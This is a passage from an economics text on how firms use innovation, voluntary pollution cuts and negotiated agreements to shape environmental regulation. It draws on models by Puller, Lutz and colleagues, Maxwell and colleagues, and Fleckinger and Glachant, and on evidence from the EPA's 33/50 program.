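These results exclude goods whose pollution does so little harm that an unregulated monopolist already produces and pollutes less than would be best. For those goods, a cap set under discretion can do better than a committed one, though Moner-Colonques and Rubio regard this as a problem for competition policy. For the pollution problems they consider, a regulator that cannot commit does better with a tax than with a cap. The 12-unit example gives the same ranking, with a social cost of 24.98 under the tax and 25.92 under the cap.

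### Innovating to burden a rival

A monopolist has no competitors, so it can only lose from a tougher standard. With competitors, a firm may gain from one if the standard costs them more. Puller (2006), in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, models both motives in four steps:

1. The regulator announces a standard, stated as the share of harm per unit of output that every firm must remove. Buyers don't care about this feature of the product.
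2. Each firm decides how much to spend on research that makes compliance cheaper.
3. The regulator sees the results and revises the standard.
4. The firms compete for customers.

Puller drops the third step to study a regulator that can commit. The table gives his results for one set of assumed costs. The last column shows each regime's improvement over no regulation, as a share of the greatest possible improvement.

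| | Harm per unit removed | Innovation | Share of possible welfare gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly, commitment | 90% | 0.12 | 98% |
| Monopoly, discretion | 77% | 0 | 83% |
| Two firms, commitment | 98% | 0.10 | 100% |
| Two firms, discretion | 97% | 0.08 | 99% |

The ratchet effect is fully present with a monopolist, which does no research because cheaper compliance would bring a stricter standard. The regulator settles for 77 percent. With two firms, the effect nearly disappears. If one does no research, the other still can, and the regulator will then tighten the standard for both. The first firm would face the stricter standard without having lowered its compliance costs.

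Economists call this second motive raising rivals' costs. In an invented example, two firms make the same product and each chooses how much to sell. The price is 12 minus their combined output, and if neither firm has any costs, each earns 16. Now one firm does research that leads the regulator to adopt a tougher standard, which adds 1 to the innovator's unit cost and 4 to its rival's. The innovator's profit before research costs rises to 21.8, and the rival's falls to 2.8. If the standard had added 1 to both firms' unit costs, each would have earned 13.4. In this market, a firm gains from a rule that raises its rival's unit cost by more than twice as much as its own.

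This works only if the innovator keeps its advantage. When Puller lets some of each firm's technology leak to the other, innovation falls from 0.08 with no leakage to 0.04 when 40 percent leaks. At 80 percent, both firms stop innovating and the standard drops from 97 to 90 percent. Good patent protection can therefore partly substitute for a regulator's ability to commit.

If one firm finds compliance inherently harder than the other does, the outcome depends on the size of the gap. With a small gap, the better-placed firm gains little from extra research, because the regulator relaxes the standard to keep the market competitive. With a larger gap, that firm innovates heavily, the regulator adopts a very strict standard, and the weaker firm leaves the market. Consumers are still better off in Puller's calculation, and pollution falls. Over part of this range, the better-placed firm innovates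 more under discretion than under commitment. If the gap is larger still, the regulator does best not to regulate.

Puller computed these thresholds from simple assumed cost curves. He warns that the results are sensitive to those curves and does not claim that the thresholds hold generally. The direction of the two motives is more robust, and both reverse under a tax. Innovation then lowers the innovator's own tax rate, which encourages innovation, but it also lowers the rate for rivals, which discourages it.

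### Cases of foot-dragging and of pushing ahead

Puller cites cases of both kinds. Analysts have claimed that American carmakers delayed emission standards for several years in the 1970s by deliberately slowing their work on the technology. California adopted a requirement for zero-emission vehicles in 1990 and then relaxed its schedule several times, because few cars that met the requirement were commercially feasible. These episodes fit the ratchet effect, but they would look much the same if the technology had been difficult, because an outsider can't easily tell whether a firm is unwilling or unable to innovate.

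In other industries, firms with an advantage pressed for tougher rules. Whirlpool invested heavily in efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for a stricter efficiency standard. Chrysler favored a higher fuel economy standard in the 1980s, after dropping many of its large cars, while General Motors and Ford generally opposed it.

The oil company Unocal went further. In the late 1980s it began research on cleaner gasoline, and in December 1990 it applied for a patent. The following June it showed Californian regulators that refiners could change certain properties of gasoline fairly cheaply, but it did not mention the application. The regulators adopted a standard in November 1991 that overlapped with the patent. Unocal did not announce its claim to royalties until January 1995, about a year and a half before the standard took effect, and courts later awarded it 5.75 cents a gallon from refiners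 that infringed the patent. The Federal Trade Commission alleged in 2003 that Unocal had kept quiet on purpose. When a law copies one company's practice, as some AI laws do, that company's costs may hardly change while its rivals' costs rise.

DuPont also stood to gain from a tougher rule when it offered to stop making ozone-damaging refrigerants, though that doesn't show it acted for that reason. Its patents on the refrigerants had expired by the 1970s, and Lyon points out in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*, his 2003 article in Regulation, that profit margins had become fairly low. DuPont spent more than $400 million developing substitutes, according to Puller, and smaller producers were far behind. A worldwide phase-out moved customers from a cheap commodity to a new product that few companies could supply. The environmental benefit was large, and Lyon thinks it probably outweighed any loss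 of competition.

Lyon contrasts DuPont's move with joint action by a whole industry, which usually aims to keep regulation away. Puller's model suggests why it matters who acts. Firms that do all their research through one joint venture can hold back together, as a monopolist would, but any member can act alone if it may also do its own research. Carmakers and oil refiners set up a joint project on cleaner gasoline in 1989, but one member, Unocal, also ran its own research.

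### When the best firm moves before the standard

Puller's leading firm wants a tougher standard because the standard raises its rival's production costs. But a standard can also make the rival's product better, which the leader may not want. *Quality Leadership when Regulatory Standards are Forthcoming* (Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell, 2000) studies two firms that sell products of different quality. All buyers prefer the better product, but they differ in how much extra they would pay for it. Quality may include environmental performance.

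In a model by Lutz and colleagues, the high-quality firm fixes its quality while the regulator is still preparing a minimum standard. The regulator sees this choice and sets the minimum. The other firm then brings its product up to that level, and the two firms compete on price. In the model, the high-quality firm uses its early move to get a weaker standard, and welfare falls as a result.

The reason is price competition. The more alike two products are, the more easily buyers switch between them and the less each firm can charge. *Strategic Quality Choice with Minimum Quality Standards* (Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell, 1998), an earlier version of the paper, finds that a minimum standard leads both firms to raise quality and cut prices. Buyers purchase more and total welfare rises, but the industry earns less because its products have become more alike. The leader therefore has reason to resist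 a standard it already exceeds.

An invented example shows how an early move can weaken the standard. The amounts that 100 buyers would pay per unit of quality are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Developing a product of quality *s* costs *s*²/2, and making copies costs nothing. Welfare is the total gain to buyers and firms.

| | No standard | Regulator moves first | Leader moves first |
|---|---|---|---|
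| Leader's quality | 25.3 | 26.4 | 24.3 |
| Other firm's quality | 4.8 | 9.6 | 9.4 |
| Leader's price | 10.8 | 9.2 | 8.3 |
| Leader's profit | 244 | 159 | 161 |
| Welfare | 692 | 741 | 714 |

With no standard, the firms keep their products far apart in quality. If the regulator moves first, it sets a minimum of 9.6, which doubles the weaker firm's quality. The leader improves its own product a little to keep its distance, but still has to cut its price. The regulator would prefer a higher minimum, but the weaker firm only just breaks even at 9.6 and would leave the market if the standard were any stricter, giving the leader a monopoly.

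If the leader moves first, it chooses a quality of only 24.3. This brings the two products closer in quality, so the weaker firm earns less at any given quality and can survive only a lower standard. The regulator still wants to keep two firms in the market, so it settles for a standard of 9.4. Compared with the middle column, the leader gains 2 and buyers lose about 29. In this example the standard barely changes, and most of the buyers' loss comes from the leader offering lower quality than it would under a standard fixed in advance.

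The public might not notice any of this, because the leader's product is still more than twice as good as the law requires, and Lutz and colleagues observe that firms often win public praise for exceeding a minimum. A large margin over the legal standard can mean that the firm has done a great deal, that the standard is low, or both.

Whether a leading firm wants a stronger or a weaker standard thus depends on how compliance affects its rivals. In Puller's model, buyers are indifferent to the regulated feature, so compliance raises a rival's costs without making its product more attractive. In the model by Lutz and colleagues, compliance improves a rival's product and makes the rival a closer competitor. Some rules have both effects. A safety standard may be expensive for a smaller firm but also make its product more attractive to cautious customers, so the leader has to weigh one effect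 against the other.

The welfare loss also depends on how beneficial the standard would be, since society loses less when a firm weakens a standard that would do little good. Farzin and Akao (2013), in *Environmental quality in a differentiated duopoly facing a minimum quality standard*, find that the effects of such a standard are generally ambiguous and depend on how easily buyers switch between the products, the firms' costs of providing quality and their market shares. A standard set at an intermediate level can even lead the lower-cost firm to reduce its quality.

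### The wait between a law and its rules

Lutz and colleagues conclude that long delays between a legislative mandate and the rules that carry it out are dangerous. Such delays are common in the United States, where Congress often orders new health, safety or environmental rules and leaves an agency to settle the technical details (Lyon and Maxwell 2004, *Influencing future regulations*). The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 also requires agencies to give notice of proposed rules and let interested parties comment on them. In the meantime, firms know that a standard is coming but not how strict it will be. A leading firm can use that time to design its product and build its factory, fixing the product's quality before the agency sets the standard.

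A legislature could close this gap by writing the number into the statute, but it would have to choose that number before knowing how much compliance would cost firms. Research during the delay could help it find out. A shorter delay gives the leader less time to commit itself and still leaves the agency some flexibility.

Early action loses one of its main benefits once a law has passed, because both sides have already paid for much of the political fight that it could have prevented. In *Corporate environmental strategies as tools to influence regulation* (1999), Lyon and Maxwell compare firms that try to stop a law with firms that accept one and try to soften its standards. They find that when firms stop a law, the savings from avoiding a political fight outweigh any loss in environmental performance, but when firms soften the standards, their profits rise by less than the harm to the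 environment.

Firms may still hold back after the agency has published its rule, because the agency also decides how strictly to enforce it. In *Self-Regulation and Regulatory Discretion*, Lyon and Maxwell (2016) model a firm whose early action reveals that it is relatively green. That action may stop a law from passing, but if one passes anyway, regulators may demand a higher level of compliance from the greener firm than from others. The ratchet can therefore operate even when the written standard is the same for every firm, and a firm that expects this may do less early on.

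## When voluntary action stops a rule from being sought

A leading firm that tries to soften a standard usually acts after a legislature has called for one. An industry can also act earlier, before anyone has campaigned for a law, to discourage a campaign. To campaign, people who want less pollution have to find each other, raise money and argue against companies that are usually better organized. If the industry has already cut some of its pollution, these people may decide that a campaign to cut the rest isn't worth the money and effort.

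### A game in three stages

Maxwell and colleagues turn this idea into a game with three stages:

1. Firms choose how much pollution to abate voluntarily, and cannot go back on the choice.
2. Consumers, who here include everyone harmed by the pollution, see what the firms have done and decide whether to pay the cost of organizing. If they organize, both sides lobby, and the result of the lobbying determines how much further abatement the law requires. If they stay out, there is no law.
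3. Firms compete to sell their product, bearing the cost of all the abatement they have taken on.

In an invented example, each unit of abatement is worth 4 to consumers and costs the industry 1. If the industry does nothing early, a consumer campaign would produce a law requiring 10 units. Consumers would spend 18 on organizing and 6 on lobbying, and the industry would spend 4 on lobbying. The law is worth 40 to consumers and the campaign costs them 24, so they organize and end up 16 ahead. The industry loses 14.

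Now suppose that each unit the industry abates early reduces what the law would require by half a unit. If it abates 8 units early, a campaign would add only 6 more. Those 6 units are worth 24 to consumers, exactly what the campaign would cost, so they have no reason to organize. The industry pays 8 instead of 14. Total abatement is 8 units, fewer than the law would have required, but consumers end up with 32 instead of 16 because they save the cost of the campaign.

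Firms usually try to keep competitors out of a market by making entry less attractive, as Rasmusen's monopolist does by threatening a price war. The industry in this model instead keeps consumers out of politics by making them better off. The early cut of 8 raises their payoff from 16 to 32 if they campaign, but it raises it by more, from 0 to 32, if they stay out.

How much the industry has to do depends on how easily consumers can organize. The table keeps everything else in the example the same.

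| Cost of organizing | Early abatement | Abatement required by law | Industry's cost | Consumers' net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 26 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 16 |
| 18 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 32 |
| 10 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 48 |
| 4 | 0 | 10 | 14 | 30 |

If organizing costs consumers 40, they would never do it, so the industry does nothing. As organizing becomes cheaper, the industry has to abate more to prevent it. At a cost of 10, the industry abates 12 units, more than the law would have required, because that still costs it less than losing a political fight. At a cost of 4, it would have to abate 15 units to keep consumers from organizing, and it prefers to be regulated. A stronger threat of regulation therefore produces more voluntary action only up to a point.

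### When both sides gain

Maxwell and colleagues find that consumers and firms can both gain when voluntary action forestalls a law. Firms gain because they act early only if it costs them less than fighting the law. Consumers' gain depends on how the firms' early abatement affects the law that consumers could still have obtained.

Consumers stay out only if they do at least as well as they would by organizing at that point. In the model, the legal requirement shrinks by less than the voluntary cut grows, so early abatement raises the total abatement consumers would get under a law. Organizing after early abatement is therefore better for them than organizing without it. If they stay out, they must also be better off than if they had organized with no early abatement.

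This condition fails in the example. Organizing again costs 18, so a campaign without early action would leave consumers with 16.

| Reduction in the legal requirement for each early unit | Early abatement that keeps consumers out | Consumers' net gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 32 |
| 1 | 4 | 16 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 |

If each unit of early abatement reduces the legal requirement by one unit, consumers end up as well off as the campaign would have left them, and only the industry gains. If each unit reduces it by two, the industry can keep consumers from campaigning with 2 units of abatement, and consumers lose half of what they would have had. This could happen if a small gesture persuades legislators that the problem is largely solved, which would greatly weaken the campaign.

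The comparison also includes the cost of the political fight. In the first row of the table, consumers get less abatement than a law would have given them and gain only because they save the 24 they would have spent on the fight. If that 24 and the industry's 4 are both real losses to society, welfare is 24 when the industry forestalls the law and 2 when it doesn't. But some political spending, such as a campaign contribution, can simply move money from one person to another. If none of the 28 were a real loss, welfare would be 30 with the law and 24 without it. Forestalling therefore gives higher welfare in this example if more than 6 of the 28 is a real loss.

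Consumers also do not share the savings equally. Someone who breathes the cleaner air but never gives money or time to a campaign saves nothing when it is called off. That person would have preferred the law, because they get the benefit of 8 units instead of 10. The finding that consumers gain applies to the group as a whole, including the activists who would have contributed to the campaign.

### What consumers can see and rely on

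Early abatement has to be binding here, as in the game where the harm is 7. If the industry could reverse it after the consumers' supporters had left, the consumers would have to pay the 18 again.

Consumers must also be able to see what the firms have done. Suppose the industry abates 2 units but consumers believe it has abated 8. They don't campaign and get a benefit of 8, although a campaign would have left them with 20. If consumers can't tell whether the industry has abated at all, it has no political reason to abate.

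American consumers had unusually good information about toxic chemicals. The Toxics Release Inventory, a public database, covers companies with ten or more employees that produce any of about 320 listed pollutants. Consumers can use it to compare companies' claims, but they can't be certain the claims are accurate because companies report their own figures.

In the three-stage game, each side decides once and no time passes between the stages, so delay does no harm. Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, study the same conflict over time and add boycotts. They find that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also leads to delays. When a regulator is present, the firm regulates itself to forestall public rules, and activists boycott it to make those rules more likely. The option of self-regulation then benefits the firm and harms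 the activists. Without a regulator, it harms the firm and benefits the activists. Maxwell and colleagues' conclusion that both sides gain therefore does not automatically carry over to a longer conflict.

### Leaving it to the other firms

The industry in the example acts as one body. When firms act separately, each may free-ride, benefiting from what others do without contributing. If voluntary action prevents a law, even the firms that did nothing avoid it.

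Suppose two equal firms share the costs in the original example. A law would cost each firm 7, including lobbying. If each abates 4 units early, there is no law and each pays 4. Neither firm wants to back out, because if it did nothing while the other abated 4, it would face a law and pay 6. But a firm that expects the other to do nothing would have to abate all 8 units itself to prevent the law. That costs more than 7, so it does nothing either. Early action by both firms and inaction by both are therefore Nash equilibria, and the firms reach the first, which is better for them, only if each expects the other to act.

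Trust is not enough if nobody knows how much abatement would keep consumers from seeking a law. Suppose each unit of early abatement costs 1 and lowers the chance of a law by 10 percentage points, and the law would cost the industry a further 14. Each unit then saves the industry 1.4 on average. A monopolist would abate, but either of two equal firms would save only 0.7 per unit and would leave the abatement to the other. A firm that bore three quarters of the law's cost would save 1.05 per unit, so it would abate alone, and its smaller rival would benefit for free.

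Voluntary action of this kind should therefore be more common in industries that have a few large firms, such as frontier AI development, or a trade association that can compel its members to act, as the American chemical makers' association did with Responsible Care. Even then, the association has to make sure that members keep their commitments.

The evidence on concentration is mixed. In *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, Innes and Sam (2008) found that American manufacturers in more concentrated industries had lower toxic releases in the 1990s, but were not clearly more likely to join a government program to reduce them. They also note that a firm in a concentrated industry may cut pollution to bring about a tougher standard that hurts its rivals, rather than to prevent one.

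### Toxic releases across the states

Maxwell and colleagues tested part of their theory by comparing releases of the seventeen unregulated toxic chemicals across American states between 1988 and 1992. If firms were trying to forestall laws, releases should have fallen fastest in states where consumers could most easily organize. They could not observe how easy it was to organize, so they used membership in environmental groups as a stand-in, reasoning that a state with many members already has much of the organization a campaign needs.

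They also included an interaction term, initial emissions multiplied by membership, so that the effect of membership could depend on how much pollution each state had to begin with. A large environmental movement threatens a dirty industry more than a clean one, because consumers have more to gain from a law. Releases did fall faster in states with both high initial emissions and a large membership.

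The researchers also tried several measures of the states' political climate, and none had a statistically significant effect. This is a problem for the explanation that firms feared new laws, since one would expect them to worry more in states whose politicians were readier to regulate. The measures may have been too crude, or firms may have feared a federal law more than a state one. But environmental membership may instead have reflected something other than the threat of laws, such as customers who preferred clean products or neighbors who complained directly to the plant.

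Even if membership does measure the political threat, the test shows only the first half of the argument, that firms respond to pressure. It does not show that consumers then gave up on a law, because it compares changes in pollution, not changes in legislation.

### The firms that joined the 33/50 program

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) named its voluntary program for those seventeen chemicals 33/50, after the two percentage cuts it asked for. The EPA first invited the 509 companies with the largest releases, which accounted for more than three quarters of the 1988 total. It eventually invited 10,167 companies, and 1,294 joined. Companies that joined had to file plans for reducing their releases, and more than 82 percent included a specific target, but the EPA could not enforce any of them.

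Comparing firms is a closer test than comparing states, because firms in the same state may face different amounts of pressure. Innes and Sam studied several hundred manufacturers that the EPA invited in 1991, about half of which joined. They measured the political pressure on each firm by membership of the Sierra Club, a large environmental organization, in the states where the firm had plants. After accounting for factors such as size, industry and past pollution, they found that a 1 percent increase in average membership raised the rate of joining by 1.4 to 2.4 percent. Releases were also lower where membership was higher, but this result was only weakly significant.

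The link with joining appears only after these adjustments. Without them, participants' plants were, on average, in states with slightly fewer Sierra Club members than nonparticipants' plants. The effect also shrinks as membership rises. In one version of the analysis, the estimated effect disappears at about one and a half times the average membership and then reverses. One would expect this pattern if firms stop trying to forestall a law once consumers can organize very cheaply, as in the last row of the table on organizing costs, but other explanations would produce the same curve.

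Innes and Sam found no support for one rival explanation, that firms joined to please environmentally minded shoppers. Firms that sold directly to consumers would have had more reason to do this, but they were no more likely to join and did not cut their releases more. There was some evidence that firms in industries threatened with boycotts were more likely to join, so membership may partly reflect fear of activists themselves, not only of the laws they might win.

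Studies disagree about whether the program reduced pollution. Between 1990 and 1996, releases of the seventeen chemicals fell by 59.3 percent at participating firms and by 42.9 percent at the others. Firms that joined may have been planning larger cuts anyway, so the difference does not measure the program's effect. Innes and Sam report that Khanna and Damon estimated that the program caused a reduction of less than 19 percent, and that Vidovic and Khanna found no effect once they accounted for changes over time that affected all firms.

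Innes and Sam made a similar allowance for time and corrected statistically for unobserved differences between firms that joined and firms that did not. They still attributed to the program a cumulative reduction equal to more than 45 percent of participants' average 1990 releases, with 70 to 85 percent of it coming in 1992, the first full year after the firms joined. The effect might have been so large and early because the planning required by the program revealed cheap ways to cut releases. Some firms may also have joined when they already had cuts under way, and a statistical correction can remove that bias only if its assumptions about unobserved differences are right. But participants in their sample had cut releases by 18.5 percent between 1988 and 1990, compared with 35.5 percent for the others, so they do not appear to have joined because they had already met the goals.

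### Asking the people who might demand a rule

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) ran survey experiments on voters, activists and government officials. In all three groups, relatively modest voluntary programs reduced support for much stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

The surveys covered six proposals: bans on selling bluefin tuna, on genetically modified food, on a class of insecticides that may harm bees, on plastic packaging for food and drink, and on wind turbines in areas where birds might be at risk, and a rule requiring all new cars to get at least 60 miles per gallon by 2020. The *Supporting Information for Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018) gives the wording. A baseline question gave arguments on both sides and asked whether the government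 should act. The next question asked whether the government should still act if all the companies in the industry had agreed to a voluntary program. In another version, only half the companies had agreed.

The programs also came in deep and shallow versions. Wind power companies, for example, would reduce bird deaths by 60 percent in the deep version and 25 percent in the shallow one. Carmakers would make every new car get at least 50 or 40 miles per gallon. The 40 mpg minimum was not far above existing law, which required new cars and light trucks to average about 38 to 39 mpg by 2020, although an average is easier to meet than a minimum for every car.

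The activists came from two sources. In late 2013, 2,374 people connected with the Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, completed the survey. They were members, donors or people who had signed up for political action alerts. The researchers also posted a petition on climate change and emailed 10,710 people who had signed it, of whom 1,722 clicked through to the next step. People who reply to such an email are unlikely to be typical even of activists, but they matter more to the theory than typical voters because they would have to do the work of organizing.

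This is better evidence on the second stage of the game than any comparison of pollution figures. It also bears on free-riding, because a firm that refuses to join leaves some of the harm in place and may make the public less willing to trust the industry to regulate itself. The survey results may partly reflect the remaining harm, since when only half the firms cut bird deaths by 60 percent, the total falls by only about 30 percent.

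In the survey questions, the model's two conditions hold by assumption. Respondents had to imagine that companies "take these steps without being required by the government," so they didn't have to wonder whether the companies would keep their word or whether anyone would check. A real pledge raises both doubts, so it may discourage campaigners less. Answering a survey also takes much less effort than campaigning for a law, and an official who opposes a ban in a questionnaire may vote differently under pressure from constituents.

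The surveys also gave respondents a narrow choice. Those who turned against a ban on bluefin tuna after hearing that companies would stop fishing in 20 percent of its waters might still have supported a law requiring companies to do that. The surveys show that voluntary action can reduce support for a strict rule, but not that it reduces support for having any rule at all.

This matters because another pair of studies reached a seemingly opposite result. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* found that a company's announcement that it is changing its practices can increase support for a law requiring the same practices of everyone, with effects that differ by people's political views. People may conclude from the company's action that the problem is real and that a solution is affordable.

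The two sets of findings are compatible, because one concerns laws that match what companies have already done and the other concerns laws that go much further. If both hold, voluntary action makes a modest law more popular and a strict law less popular. An industry might then still face a law, but one that requires little beyond what its leading firms already do. In the model of Maxwell and colleagues, consumers who organize always get whatever law the lobbying contest produces, so the model leaves out any change in what the public considers a reasonable law.

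### From opinions to laws and inspections

Linking opinions to legislation is harder. A researcher would need to know which laws would have passed if firms had done nothing. The industries most threatened by a law are also the most likely to act, so a simple comparison could find more laws where firms had done more voluntarily, even if each voluntary step had made a law less likely. Officials who want a law can also decide how hard to push for it, which affects the outcome separately from what consumers do.

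Laws and voluntary programs are not always alternatives, either. Inaraja Vera (2025), in *Voluntary Regulation*, points out that American statutes such as the Inflation Reduction Act and the Farm Bill authorize billions of dollars in spending and rely heavily on persuading firms and people to change their behavior. A count of new statutes would treat these as successes for regulation, although they impose few of the mandates an industry might have wanted to avoid.

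Enforcement is easier to study, because inspectors visit some plants and not others under the same law. The EPA had said that joining 33/50 would not affect enforcement. Innes and Sam tested this with records of inspections and enforcement actions under the Clean Air Act at 1,257 plants from 1989 to 1995. Enforcement actions could range from a notice of violation to a criminal charge. The table gives the average yearly share of plants with at least one inspection and the share with at least one enforcement action, unadjusted for differences between the firms.

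| | 1989–91 | 1992–95 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspected, firm joined 33/50 | 32.3% | 30.2% |
| Inspected, firm stayed out | 25.4% | 28.2% |
| Enforcement action, firm joined | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Enforcement action, firm stayed out | 6.1% | 10.6% |

Enforcement actions became more common in both groups, but the increase was smaller for firms that had joined. Inspections became slightly less common for those firms and more common for the others. After adjusting for plant and firm characteristics, Innes and Sam estimated that by 1995 participation had reduced the chance of an enforcement action by 44 percent, the chance of any inspection by 26 percent, and the number of inspections by 37 percent. The reduction in enforcement actions was clear in 1992 and 1995 but smaller and not statistically significant in 1993 and 1994.

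Firms seem to have anticipated this treatment, since those with the most to gain from a friendlier regulator joined more often. A company that had faced an enforcement action in 1989 or 1990 was about 12 percentage points more likely to join, and the likelihood also rose with the number of past inspections.

The EPA and its state counterparts appear to have demanded less of the firms that volunteered, the opposite of the ratchet effect that Lyon and Maxwell expect in enforcement. The written law had not changed, but it is weaker in practice for a plant that inspectors visit less often.

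Lighter inspection may not harm the public, since inspectors could do more good elsewhere if participants really were polluting less and managing their plants better. Innes and Sam found that lower releases accounted for a further fall in inspections of about 6.4 percent, on top of the 37 percent, so inspectors were treating participants more leniently than their releases alone would explain. The study can't show whether participants also committed fewer violations that inspectors would have found, or whether some violations went unnoticed because no one inspected.

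Innes and Sam argue that such rewards can be good policy, because firms may not join a voluntary program without them. The EPA later offered some openly through its Performance Track program, which gave participants less frequent reporting requirements, more flexible air permits and faster reviews of water permits. Outsiders can at least weigh a reward written into a program's terms against what the firms have done to earn it.

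## Voluntary agreements and the threat of legislation

A voluntary agreement is a target that a firm negotiates with the regulator. The firm signs mainly to avoid a law, so it will concede more if it thinks a law is likely. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, mention that German energy companies made agreements under the threat of a carbon tax, and Norwegian firms under the threat of a tax on packaging. A firm that expects to negotiate may also cut pollution on its own beforehand to get an easier target.

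### What each side will accept

*Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli 1998) presents an early and influential model in which a regulator negotiates with one firm, and both know that a law may follow if the talks fail. Under this threat, there is always some agreement that benefits both sides, as *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli 1997) had already found. A higher probability of legislation generally leads to a larger cut in pollution.

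In an invented example, a cut of *q* is worth 2*q* to the public and costs the firm *q*². Welfare is the difference, 2*q* − *q*², which is highest at a cut of 1. The law would require that cut, which would cost the firm 1 and yield welfare of 1. Without a law or an agreement, the firm cuts nothing and welfare is 0.

Suppose the law has a 50 percent chance of passing if the talks fail. The firm then expects to pay 0.5, so it will accept any cut up to 0.71, the level that costs 0.5. The regulator expects welfare of 0.5 if the talks fail, and a guaranteed cut of 0.29 would give the same. Both sides therefore prefer any target between 0.29 and 0.71 to letting the talks fail.

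| Chance of a law | Lowest target the regulator accepts | Highest target the firm accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| 25% | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 90% | 0.68 | 0.95 |

A deal is possible because each further unit of abatement costs more than the last. A certain cut of 0.5 costs the firm 0.25, while an even chance of having to cut 1 costs it 0.5 on average. Where the target falls within the range both sides would accept depends on bargaining power, the ability to hold out for a better deal. With a 50 percent chance of legislation, a tough regulator gets more than twice the cut that a weak one gets.

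In this example, the firm would accept the ideal cut of 1 only if a law were certain to pass. But an agreement may let the firm use cheaper methods than the law would prescribe. If complying with the law would cost the firm 1.25, it would accept the full cut when the chance of a law was 80 percent. Segerson and Miceli likewise find that a strong enough threat makes the ideal cut possible but does not guarantee it.

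These agreements raise welfare partly because the model's regulator wants to raise welfare and would refuse a deal that lowered it. A real agency may have other aims, such as announcing a deal. Hansen (1997), in *Environmental Regulation through Voluntary Agreements*, warns that agreements can increase firms' compliance costs and reduce welfare.

### A regulator that has to work for its law

So far the chance of a law has been a fixed number. In the model by Fleckinger and Glachant, it depends on the regulator's effort, which the firm can influence in advance. The game has three steps:

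1. The firm makes an early cut, *r*, which it can't undo.
2. The firm and the regulator try to agree on a target. If they succeed, the firm meets it and the regulator gives up the law.
3. If they fail, the regulator proposes a law requiring the cut that is best for society, and decides how much effort to put behind it. The law passes with probability *p*. If it doesn't pass, the cut stays at *r*.

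Suppose the benefits and costs are the same as before, and a probability *p* of passing a law costs the regulator *p*². Backward induction starts with the last step, where a law would raise welfare from 2*r* − *r*² to 1, a gain of (1 − *r*)². The regulator increases its effort until the marginal cost, 2*p*, equals this gain. The chance of a law is therefore (1 − *r*)²/2, which is 50 percent if the firm has done nothing and falls as *r* rises.

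The chance falls for other costs and benefits too. Write *U*(*q*) for the welfare from a cut of *q*, *q*\* for the best cut and *γ*(*p*) for the cost of the regulator's effort. The regulator chooses *p* to maximize

*p* *U*(*q*\*) + (1 − *p*) *U*(*r*) − *γ*(*p*).

At the best choice, the marginal cost of effort equals the gain from a law:

*γ*′(*p*) = *U*(*q*\*) − *U*(*r*).

A larger early cut raises *U*(*r*), which lowers the right side, so the marginal cost on the left must fall too. Marginal cost rises with the probability *p*, so *p* must also fall. Differentiating both sides with respect to *r* gives *p*′(*r*) = −*U*′(*r*)/*γ*″(*p*), which is negative as long as *r* is below *q*\*. The proof assumes only that abatement is worthwhile up to *q*\* and that marginal cost rises with *p*.

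### When a law is the only option

Suppose first that the regulator can't negotiate, so the game skips the second step. The firm pays 1 if the law passes and *r*² if it doesn't, so its expected cost is *p* + (1 − *p*)*r*². The first small cuts cost almost nothing and lower the odds of a law, so the firm always makes some. Its expected cost is lowest at an early cut of about 0.355, where 2*r* = (1 − *r*)²(1 + 2*r*).

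| | No early cut | Early cut of 0.355 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a law | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Expected total cut | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Firm's expected cost | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Cost of the regulator's effort | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Welfare | 0.25 | 0.63 |

The law becomes much less likely, but welfare more than doubles. To see why welfare must rise, suppose the regulator ignored the early cut and worked as hard as before. The law would pass just as often for the same effort, but when it failed, the public would still have the cut of 0.355, so welfare would be 0.54. The regulator actually works less, which it would choose only if that raised welfare further.

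This gain goes to the firm and the regulator. The firm saves 0.19 because it is less likely to face the expensive law, and the regulator saves 0.21 in effort that it can use on other problems. The people who suffer from the pollution are marginally worse off, because the expected cut in pollution falls from 0.50 to 0.49. Early action is a large improvement in this example if every cost is counted, though someone who cares only about pollution could reasonably say it did no good.

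### When the two sides can bargain

Suppose the regulator can now negotiate and has all the bargaining power. It asks for the largest cut the firm would accept, which costs the firm as much as it expects to pay if the talks fail. If the firm has made no early cut, that expected cost is 0.50, so the agreed target is about 0.71 and welfare is about 0.91. With an early cut of 0.355, the expected cost falls to 0.31, the target to about 0.55 and welfare to about 0.80. The target includes the early cut, so the firm only has to cut about another 0.2 after signing.

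The same early cut therefore raises welfare when there is no bargaining, because it protects the public if the law fails. When the two sides can bargain, they always reach a deal, so the legislature never votes and the public never needs that protection. The agreement also spares the regulator its effort, with or without the early cut. The cut's only remaining effect is to give the firm less to fear from a breakdown in negotiations, which lowers welfare.

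Fleckinger and Glachant prove in general that if a firm knows it will negotiate, any early cut it makes lowers welfare. The firm makes an early cut only if this lowers the agreed target. Any agreed target is already below the cut that would be best for society, so lowering the target always lowers welfare.

### A weak negotiator

Whether the firm acts early depends on bargaining power. An early cut helps the firm by making a law less likely, but it also means less harm to the public if negotiations fail, so the regulator can more easily reject a deal. The second effect matters most when the regulator is weak, because a weak regulator gets little more from a deal than it would have had without one. If the firm improved what the regulator would get without a deal, it would have to concede more to reach one.

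Fleckinger and Glachant give the regulator a share of bargaining power, *α*, between 0 and 1. The agreed target is the one that maximizes the regulator's gain from the deal raised to the power *α*, times the firm's gain raised to the power 1 − *α*. This is the generalized Nash bargaining solution, a standard way of predicting how two sides split a gain. For the example, it gives these results:

| Regulator's share of bargaining power | Early cut | Target without and with the early cut | Welfare without and with the early cut |
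|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.13 | 0.25 |
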